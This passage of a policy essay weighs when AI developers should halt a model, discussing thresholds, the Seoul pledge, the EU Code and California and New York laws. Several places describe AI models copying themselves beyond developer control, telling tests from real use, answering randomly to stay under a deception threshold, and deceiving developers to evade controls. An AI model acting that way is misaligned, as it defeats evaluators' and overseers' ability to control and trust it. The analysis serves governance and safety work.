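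In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risks. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse. He argues that risk analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty and need not ask experts for probabilities at all. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends such probability estimates, partly because they let others check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting milestones such as benchmark scores, but being right about benchmarks is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

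The argument also has less force against the NIST sentence than against a law. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and they allow that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. NIST was giving voluntary advice to organisations about particular systems. The developer of the biology model has to judge only whether this model would help someone make a pathogen. That is a much narrower question than the chance of human extinction by 2100, although tests may not answer it conclusively.

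### Resilience as an alternative to halting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology whose effects will spread gradually. To protect people from harms such as the epidemic, they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm. This involves preparing for attacks and accidents so that they are less likely to cause harm and do less damage when they do.

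Even with good instructions from the biology model, a terrorist would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skills. Governments could require better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, track access to dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. These defences would also work against people whom halting the biology model would not stop, such as someone who learned from a textbook or used a rival model whose developer had refused to halt.

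Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can put the main defences inside the model, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A marketer and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email. Email filters and browser protections can catch the fraud later. This reasoning is less convincing for the biology model, since few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a virus more deadly.

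Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restrictions on who can have powerful AI would not last, because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost of training one keeps falling. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect every user, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so withholding a capability would delay its spread by a few months at most.

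Kapoor and Narayanan take their main precedents from computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have made good use of them. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released it. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. But people survived those attacks and learned from them, so the attacks are a poor guide to an epidemic that kills a million people.

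Narayanan and Kapoor treat the danger of an AI escaping human control separately, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They expect badly behaved systems to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts them with important ones, and they regard AI deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

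The asteroid comparison can also support a halt, because the argument from irreversibility favours waiting when better evidence is coming. Astronomers could keep measuring YR4 without affecting its path, but a developer who releases a system while research continues may cause the harm being studied.

The 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contains a useful test for government action. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more "extraordinary", and demand a stronger justification for it, the more it has these features:

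- It is precautionary, responding to "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones".
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal democratic processes, for example through emergency powers.

A government order to withdraw the biology model could have all of these features. A developer that follows NIST's advice and withholds its own model is also taking a precaution, but it isn't coercing anyone else or evading a legislature. So the objections that Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize most, about liberty and state power, hardly apply to a voluntary halt. They also say that precaution can be warranted when the justification is strong enough, so they allow exceptions to the narrower rule.

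Relying on resilience is difficult in practice because much of it doesn't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record as underwhelming and warn that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model has to consider current defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A halt of a few months might be worthwhile if governments and companies used the time to strengthen their defences, and such a halt would be consistent with the NIST sentence.

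Some resilience measures could also backfire. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend encouraging competition and the open release of models, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Yet they also want policies that do no harm if their assumptions prove wrong. Open release does badly by that standard, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

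One can support resilience without thinking that AI is an ordinary technology. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy while discussing systems much more advanced than today's. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is a normal technology, but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct because defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. Resilience is a good idea on most views of AI and makes a halt necessary in fewer cases, but the argument for it does not show that a developer should release a system when the defences are missing.

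### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

Other critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as discrimination, exploitation of workers and the spread of false information. They include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

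Some critics add that AI companies benefit when hypothetical threats distract from present harm. An article in The Wire Science suggests that warning about such threats requires much less sacrifice from these companies than dealing with the harm they are causing now. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of warnings that cost a company nothing, but it is a poor objection to a halting rule, because a company that withholds a finished product loses revenue.

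People who focus on present harms don't necessarily oppose halting. In its comments on the second draft, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, asked NIST for more guidance on whether organisations should build or deploy an AI system at all, including how to consider alternatives that don't use AI. An organisation that seriously considered that question might stop more systems than one that worried only about catastrophe. For example, the benefits office whose software cut off needy families might never have bought it.

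In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

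The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Across the studies, the questions that followed covered whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be.

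The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher. In the third study, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

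One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the significance of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple hypotheses, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The larger third study found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be due to chance. The earlier drop was probably a fluke, though one failure to repeat it doesn't prove that.

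*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after reading five headlines. Critics such as Gebru and Bender also worry about what legislators, journalists and funders do over several years, and spending or lawmaking could change even if public opinion did not. Hoes put the result more carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

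The critics may have a better point about persuasion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. That might be a good reason for campaigners to talk about those threats instead. But a developer deciding whether to release the biology model has to consider how dangerous it is, whether or not the public responds to warnings about epidemics.

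## The case for thresholds fixed in advance

The developer of the biology model will find it hard to judge the model fairly once it is finished. By then the company will have spent the money, promised the product to customers and perhaps watched a rival release something similar. People who hold the middle view want the company to decide and write down much earlier what would make a model too dangerous to release. They accept that a halt can be right before anyone gets hurt, but they don't think a general forecast of disaster justifies one.

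The usual way to fix a threshold in advance is an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes these as commitments to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment if necessary. Karnofsky thought that even the most powerful models of the time could not yet pose catastrophic risks. That made the commitments easy to accept, because a company could sign one without stopping anything, and someone who thought the dangerous capabilities would never arrive had little to lose by agreeing.

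### A biological example in six steps

The developer of the biology model could write and apply such a commitment as follows. The example is invented, except for the 25-point line in step 4, which researchers at Berkeley proposed.

1. Choose a harm. The company picks an epidemic that somebody starts deliberately and that kills about a million people.
2. Describe how it could come about. A person with no scientific training gets help from the model with a plan, obtains the materials, does the laboratory work and releases the pathogen.
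3. Name the capability that would make this possible. The company's experts think most such people would fail for lack of a workable plan, so the dangerous capability is helping a novice produce one.
4. Set a test. Some volunteers write plans using only the internet, while others also use the model with its safeguards switched off, and experts grade the results. A model meets the test if it raises the share of workable plans by at least 25 percentage points.
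5. Fix the safeguards. A model that meets the test must refuse such requests even when skilled people try to trick it, a separate filter must catch dangerous answers, and the company must protect the model from theft.
6. Halt if the model meets the test and any of the safeguards is missing.

Suppose 30% of the volunteers with only the internet produce a workable plan, compared with 58% of those who also have the model. The difference is 28 percentage points, so the model reaches the threshold. If the filter isn't ready, the company holds the model back. If the filter works three months later and outside testers fail to get past it, the company can release the model, even though it is just as capable as before.

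The procedure defines the vague words in NIST's advice. The risk is "present" when the model meets the test, and "sufficiently managed" when the safeguards work.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The 25-point rise is a capability threshold, a stated ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold is more direct because it sets how probable and severe a harm can be before the company refuses to accept it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two and describes how other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

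Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then map how a model could lead to harm, and work out how capable it could be before the risk crossed that limit.

Suppose the developer of the biology model will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model causes the epidemic. Its experts make these estimates:

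- Someone who would use the model makes a serious attempt once every five years, or 0.2 times a year.
- The model raises the chance that this person has a workable plan by 25 points, or 0.25.
- A workable plan leads to an epidemic on that scale 2% of the time, or 0.02.

Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.001, or a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, which is ten times the company's limit. The risk would stay within the limit only if the model raised the share of workable plans by no more than 2.5 percentage points. A capability threshold of 25 points would therefore be far too lax, but nobody could tell that without also estimating the risk.

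The calculation also allows for the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want. If better screening of orders for biological materials meant that only 1 in 500 workable plans succeeded, the risk at 25 points would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the company could keep the 25-point threshold.

Koessler and colleagues advise against dropping the capability threshold and deciding on estimated risk for now, because the estimates are too unreliable. In the example, the company can measure the 25 points in a study, but the other two numbers are largely guesses. If either is wrong by a factor of ten, the risk estimate will be too. Capability tests are much less uncertain, so the researchers recommend that companies rely mainly on those.

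They still think the risk threshold is worth having. It lets a company compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths. Without one, the company might tolerate a far higher risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens without noticing. A risk threshold also makes the company consider probability. The researchers found that AI companies setting capability thresholds seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict or too lax.

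The main argument for fixing a threshold in advance is that it limits motivated reasoning. Once a company has seen a risk estimate, it has strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. It has less room to do so if it has already published a limit.

Standards in other industries vary too much to be of much help in choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. But some risks are clearly unacceptable under any of these standards. In one of the more lenient examples, British regulators treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances as unacceptable. The biology model's epidemic is ten times as likely and would kill a thousand times as many people.

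The period a threshold covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit the business calendar but could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

These researchers would let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that it estimates allows too much risk, either because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible when estimates are poor, but it weakens the argument about motivated reasoning, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find a reason to distrust an unwelcome estimate.

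### Where researchers would draw the line

Four of the Berkeley researchers who wrote to NIST had already tried to give organisations a way to assess catastrophic risk. Their paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), adapted the impact scale from NIST's 2012 security guide. They revised the paper in February 2023, a month after NIST published version 1.0 of its framework.

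Their scale gives a "high" rating to an event that could have a severe or catastrophic effect on an organisation, on individuals or on society. To NIST's wording they added factors that could lead to catastrophe for society, including:

- failures that strike many critical services at once
- bias that affects a large part of the population in the same way
- a system with many high-impact uses or misuses beyond its intended one
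- a system that can help improve the most advanced AI
- badly chosen goals that cause large harms

The scale would make a poor halting rule by itself. Its examples of a severe or catastrophic effect include major financial loss and harm to individuals "involving loss of life", so a delivery robot that might kill one pedestrian could arguably get the same rating as the biology model. The scale also omits probability, as NIST's original does.

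The paper's advice on timing is closer to an if-then commitment. Barrett and colleagues tell organisations to identify in advance the events that should trigger a new assessment or some other response, such as a safeguard that stops working as expected or the arrival of much more powerful AI sooner than planned. They also warn against ignoring a scenario, especially a potentially catastrophic one, just because nobody can yet measure its probability or consequences.

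Besides accrued risk, which comes from many small chances, the Future of Life Institute described accumulated risk, in which small harms build up into a major one, and latent risk, in which a harm is absent at release but appears later with new uses or abilities. Compounding risk appears only when something else also goes wrong. A company that tested a biology model only once, before launch, could miss all of these, so a commitment needs to include dates or events that trigger a repeat test.

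The most detailed proposals come from another Berkeley group. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest thresholds for eight kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk | A model crosses the line if, for example |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources |
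| Cyberattacks | it can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomy | it can replicate itself or copy itself out of its developer's control |
| Persuasion and manipulation | it makes fraud more effective than existing methods do |
| Deception | it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators |
| Toxicity | it complies with requests for illegal toxic content |
| Discrimination | its bias exceeds industry standards and causes substantially unequal outcomes |
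| Socioeconomic disruption | it can displace so many jobs that large groups have no means to live |

This covers much more than the catastrophes NIST seems to have had in mind. Raman and colleagues argue that a narrow focus on spectacular misuse neglects harms that build up gradually.

Most of these lines depend on words such as "substantially", but for weapons the researchers give numbers. They would consider the risk intolerable if the model did any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

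- It raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It improved the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of attack plans by at least 25 points.
- It took a novice at least halfway to expert level, provided that this was a gain of at least 10 points.

For example, if novices scored 20 on a test and experts scored 80, a model that raised novices' scores to 50 would cross the threshold.

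The researchers chose these numbers to lie above the smallest effect a study can detect and below a severe one. They don't want to punish developers for running sensitive tests that find small effects. They also want a safety margin, so they set the line halfway to expert level. These aims are reasonable, but they don't connect the 25 points to any particular probability of an attack, and the calculation for the biology model shows how much that can matter.

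A much stricter threshold would be hard to use because the number of volunteers a study needs grows roughly with the square of the precision required. Detecting an increase of 2.5 points takes about 100 times as many people as detecting an increase of 25 points.

Raman and colleagues propose a more tentative threshold for deception. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only while it is being tested. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk, and have its developers stop scaling it up, once it can tell the two apart at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They would make an exception if there were strong evidence that the model acts as its developers intend. They admit that a deceptive model could stay below the threshold by answering at random.

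The group describes intolerable risks as "absolute", meaning that no benefit would justify them. Yet it also says that crossing some of its thresholds should lead to stronger risk management, not an immediate halt. These positions are consistent if the thresholds are early warnings, set well before the intolerable point. For example, the biology model might help novices write excellent plans but still pose a tolerable risk because they can't get the materials. The group sets its thresholds cautiously because it lacks reliable estimates of factors like access to materials.

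### The Seoul pledge and the EU Code

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made public commitments of this kind, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them. Each also agreed to explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models were to crossing them.

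Under the pledge, companies would continue developing and deploying a system only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below those thresholds.

The Seoul commitments are firmer than the NIST sentence in one respect, because the companies promised to stop while NIST only recommended it. But the commitments are voluntary, and they let each company define what it will not accept, whereas NIST names catastrophic risk as unacceptable. The companies may base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

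The EU has given some legal backing to a similar procedure. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, roughly the large-scale risks these models create. Providers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a separate step in which the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable.

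For this step, the provider divides each risk into tiers based on what the model can do. It can also use risk estimates or evidence about how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

The provider then compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin large enough to allow for tests that miss some of what the model can do, later improvements in the model, and users who get around the safeguards. The developer of the biology model might therefore act at a rise of 20 points instead of 25.

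If the risk is acceptable, the provider may proceed. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the provider must first make it acceptable. This can mean withholding the model, restricting who can use it, withdrawing it or recalling it. The provider then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

For each risk with tiers, the Code also requires the provider to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. A company that expects to reach the 25-point tier in a year has time to build the filter and might avoid a halt.

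Providers have to judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately, because a model can stay just below several limits and still be too dangerous. Koessler and colleagues give an example from rocket launches. US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, but later replaced them with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, about the sum of the three.

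The Code leaves each provider to propose its own criteria for acceptable risk and send its framework to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. Before putting a model on the market, the provider must also give the office a detailed justification for proceeding and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Analysts at CSET, the Georgetown centre where Lohn works, judged that the chapter's minimum standard went far beyond industry practice at the time. The arrangement is a considerable improvement on a voluntary pledge, though much depends on how hard the AI Office is prepared to press a company whose criteria are too lax.

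### Can developers bind themselves?

An obvious weakness of this approach is that developers mostly write their own thresholds. The developer of the biology model could require a 60-point rise, or choose a test so narrow that no model would cross the threshold. The Seoul text calls for input from "trusted actors", including a company's home government "as appropriate", but it gives none of them a veto.

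Supporters of thresholds generally agree that someone other than AI companies should set them. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice. Raman and colleagues think industry self-regulation has proved inadequate, and cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt a model immediately when it crossed a threshold. That is encouraging, but companies usually have commercial reasons not to halt one. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the end of the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

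Regulators would still need the companies' help. A company knows what its model can do, while a government may have secret intelligence about how many people want to start an epidemic and how well society could stop them. In the calculation for the biology model, the company can best supply the 25 points and the government the other two numbers.

A company under a strict limit could also understate the risk in its estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that no one assessor can easily steer the final estimate. This helps against one dishonest assessor, but not against a bias they all share. If five assessors each give half the true probability and the company multiplies their answers, the result is 32 times too low. Outside assessors would be better protection, and Koessler and colleagues recommend them too.

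Developers can also revise a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. The Seoul commitments allow a company's approach to "evolve", provided the company publicly explains the change. The EU Code requires companies to keep a changelog with the reasons for every update and to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Neither rule stops a company from loosening a threshold the week before a model would cross it.

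Companies need some freedom to revise their thresholds, since a threshold written two years earlier may rest on a mistake. If a company publishes its reasons for a change, outsiders can at least see whether it learned something or had a product to sell. A regulator could go further and apply any looser threshold only to models whose testing had not yet begun.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader complaint about slipping standards. It imagines a commitment made in 2020 to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that companies should pause now because models have since done such things or come close. This is a little unfair, because conditions for 2020 are easy to choose after seeing what happened, and a model that deceives someone in an experiment may not be dangerous.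 But the complaint has some merit, because people tend to find a capability less alarming once it exists. That is a good reason to put thresholds in writing beforehand.

A threshold can also weaken while its wording stays the same. Suppose each new biology model raises the share of workable plans novices produce by 10 points, and the company compares each model only with its predecessor. No model meets the 25-point test, yet after three releases the share has risen by 30 points. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar danger among competitors, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. Raman and colleagues mention that Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used the information available on the web in about 2023 as its baseline.

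Finally, nobody can write a threshold for a harm they haven't thought of. The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must manage. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists them as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, using evidence from past incidents and similar models, and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. This should reveal some of the dangers missing from the list, but a provider that finds one the week before release will not have defined a tier for it.

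The best reply is to keep a general ground for halting alongside the specific thresholds. If testers discovered that the biology model could help a novice sabotage a city's water supply, a developer whose commitments covered only epidemics would have crossed none of its thresholds. It could still follow the NIST sentence and hold the model back while it worked out how serious the danger was.

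## Whether catastrophe can be defined precisely enough to act on

To hold that model back under the NIST sentence, the developer would have to decide that sabotaging a city's water supply is a catastrophe, a word NIST does not define. People who want catastrophic risk to be a separate ground can accept a rough definition, because the cases that worry them most, such as an epidemic that kills a million people, would count under any definition. Those who would halt only for imminent or demonstrated harm can cite the missing definition as a reason to drop catastrophic risk as a ground, although "severe" and "significant" are also imprecise. Supporters of thresholds think developers can act on catastrophic risk once they replace the word with a test.

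Legislators and AI companies have written several definitions of catastrophe since 2023. Their numerical thresholds range from 50 casualties to thousands, and from $500 million in damage to hundreds of billions. The texts differ just as much on what a developer must do when a model meets the definition.

### Definitions in law and company policy

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which used the term "critical harm", in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state enacted a milder law that uses the term "catastrophic risk". Both texts are in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

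New York's legislature first passed the version of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), then replaced it with the version in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the term "severe harm".

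| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Money | Link to the model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "mass casualties", no number | $500 million or more | "caused or materially enabled" | no use or release if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act as passed | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | "caused or materially enabled", with extra conditions if a person does the harm | no deployment if the risk is unreasonable |
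| SB 53 | more than 50 in a single incident | more than $1 billion in a single incident | "materially contribute" | publish and report |
| RAISE Act as amended | same as SB 53 | same as SB 53 | same as SB 53 | publish and report |
| EU AI Act | no number | no number | specific to high-impact capabilities | assess and mitigate; under the Code of Practice, withhold the model if necessary |
| OpenAI's framework | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars | a capability that creates a new danger | safeguards before release, with an exception if a rival has released a similar model |
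| Seoul pledge (Anthropic, Google, Meta and others) | each company decides | each company decides | each company decides | no development or deployment if safeguards can't keep the risk below the line |

The four state texts apply only to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Union presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities at a tenth of that amount.

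The state texts also require a particular kind of event. SB 53 lists three: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents these events as alternatives to the casualties or damage, but the statute requires one of the events as well as the casualties or damage, so helping someone make a chemical weapon that could injure at most ten people is not a catastrophic risk in California.

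### What a developer must do

SB 1047, one of the two stricter bills, would have barred a developer from using a model or releasing it to others if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The other, the original RAISE Act, had a similar rule that also covered both use and release. Both bills made exceptions for purposes such as training and testing. In either state, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to enforce the rule.

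New York removed its ban on releasing dangerous models when it amended the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. In the Assembly's version of the amending bill, the legislature replaced the entire original article with a new one that contains no such ban. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that New York and California now share one definition of catastrophic risk.

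The new article bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer of the biology model could meet these requirements without making the model any safer.

A duty to halt can still arise indirectly. Both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If the developer of the biology model had published the six-step commitment from the previous section, releasing the model without a working filter would break the law. The developer could avoid this by loosening the framework first, as long as it published the new version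 and its reasons within 30 days. It could also write a vague framework from the start, and fining companies for breaking their commitments gives them some reason to do so.

Anthropic's promises have become less definite, though it changed them before New York's law took effect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that the benefits exceed the risks. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and an appendix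 on commitments related to competitors.

OpenAI's release decisions also depend partly on its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Under its earlier policy, it would not have released anything above "medium" risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The new document refers to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which is close to California's wording.

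The Seoul pledge let Google and Meta define intolerable risk for themselves, but California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in law. Any developer with revenue above $500 million that trains a large enough model must publish how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk under that definition.

### Where to draw the line on size

Legislators have changed the casualty threshold for a catastrophe even within one state. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the final law set it at 50. New York lowered its threshold from 100 to 50 when it copied California's definition.

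US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes 100 deaths equivalent to $1 billion in damage, so the death and damage thresholds in New York's original definition matched. There is no evidence that its drafters calculated them that way. Lowering the death threshold to 50 while keeping the damage threshold at $1 billion implies a value of $20 million a life. OpenAI's definition implies something like $100 million, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. These comparisons treat every casualty as a death, but the definitions also count serious injuries. An accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet SB 53's casualty threshold.

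Size is the easiest difficulty to deal with in defining catastrophe, because a legislature or a company can pick a threshold that everyone else can see. Even an arbitrary number can be useful, as speed limits are.

Where the threshold should be depends on what a developer must do when a model crosses it. If the developer only has to write a report, a low threshold adds little work and gives the government early notice. If the developer has to halt, a threshold of 50 serious injuries is hard to defend, since a coach company runs that risk every day. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold for "severe harm" so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its threshold for financial damage is at least 200 times California's. A developer that used OpenAI's figures to decide when to halt would disregard the sabotage of a water supply that killed 900 people,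 which most readers of the NIST sentence would probably call a catastrophe.

### Harms with no natural count

Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers abroad and does nothing for a year. It has injured nobody and destroyed no property, but many safety researchers would regard the escape itself as a disaster. SB 53 covers evasion of control only as a cause of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The developer would therefore have to judge, without knowing what the escaped copy would do, whether it was likely to cause harm on that scale later.

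The escape might not even count as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, which developers must report to the state, because loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The original RAISE Act was broader, requiring a report within 72 hours if a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, escaped in a way that gave evidence of increased danger, whether or not anyone was hurt.

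Harm to democracy is even harder to quantify. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the European Union's AI Act, lists negative effects on "democratic processes" as an example of systemic risk, alongside major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, but gives no number for any of them. If a model wrote a million fake letters from voters and a government dropped a policy as a result, nobody could convert the harm into a number of deaths or dollars.

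The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's revised framework treats a capability as relevant to severe risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. In the same revision, according to Fortune, OpenAI moved the risk of manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service, under which it would restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes a framework easier to apply, but it also excludes even serious dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

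Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing for an ability instead of counting the harm. This works fairly well for loss of control, since testers can check whether a model can copy itself to another server. But thresholds based on abilities can still be difficult to word. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and it referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. By early April readers had pointed out that this language was unclear, and Anthropic published a clearer definition.

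### How much the model must contribute

Somebody who starts an epidemic will have used many products, including a phone and a search engine, and nobody wants to withdraw those. A definition therefore has to distinguish the products that made a real difference to the outcome from those that were merely used.

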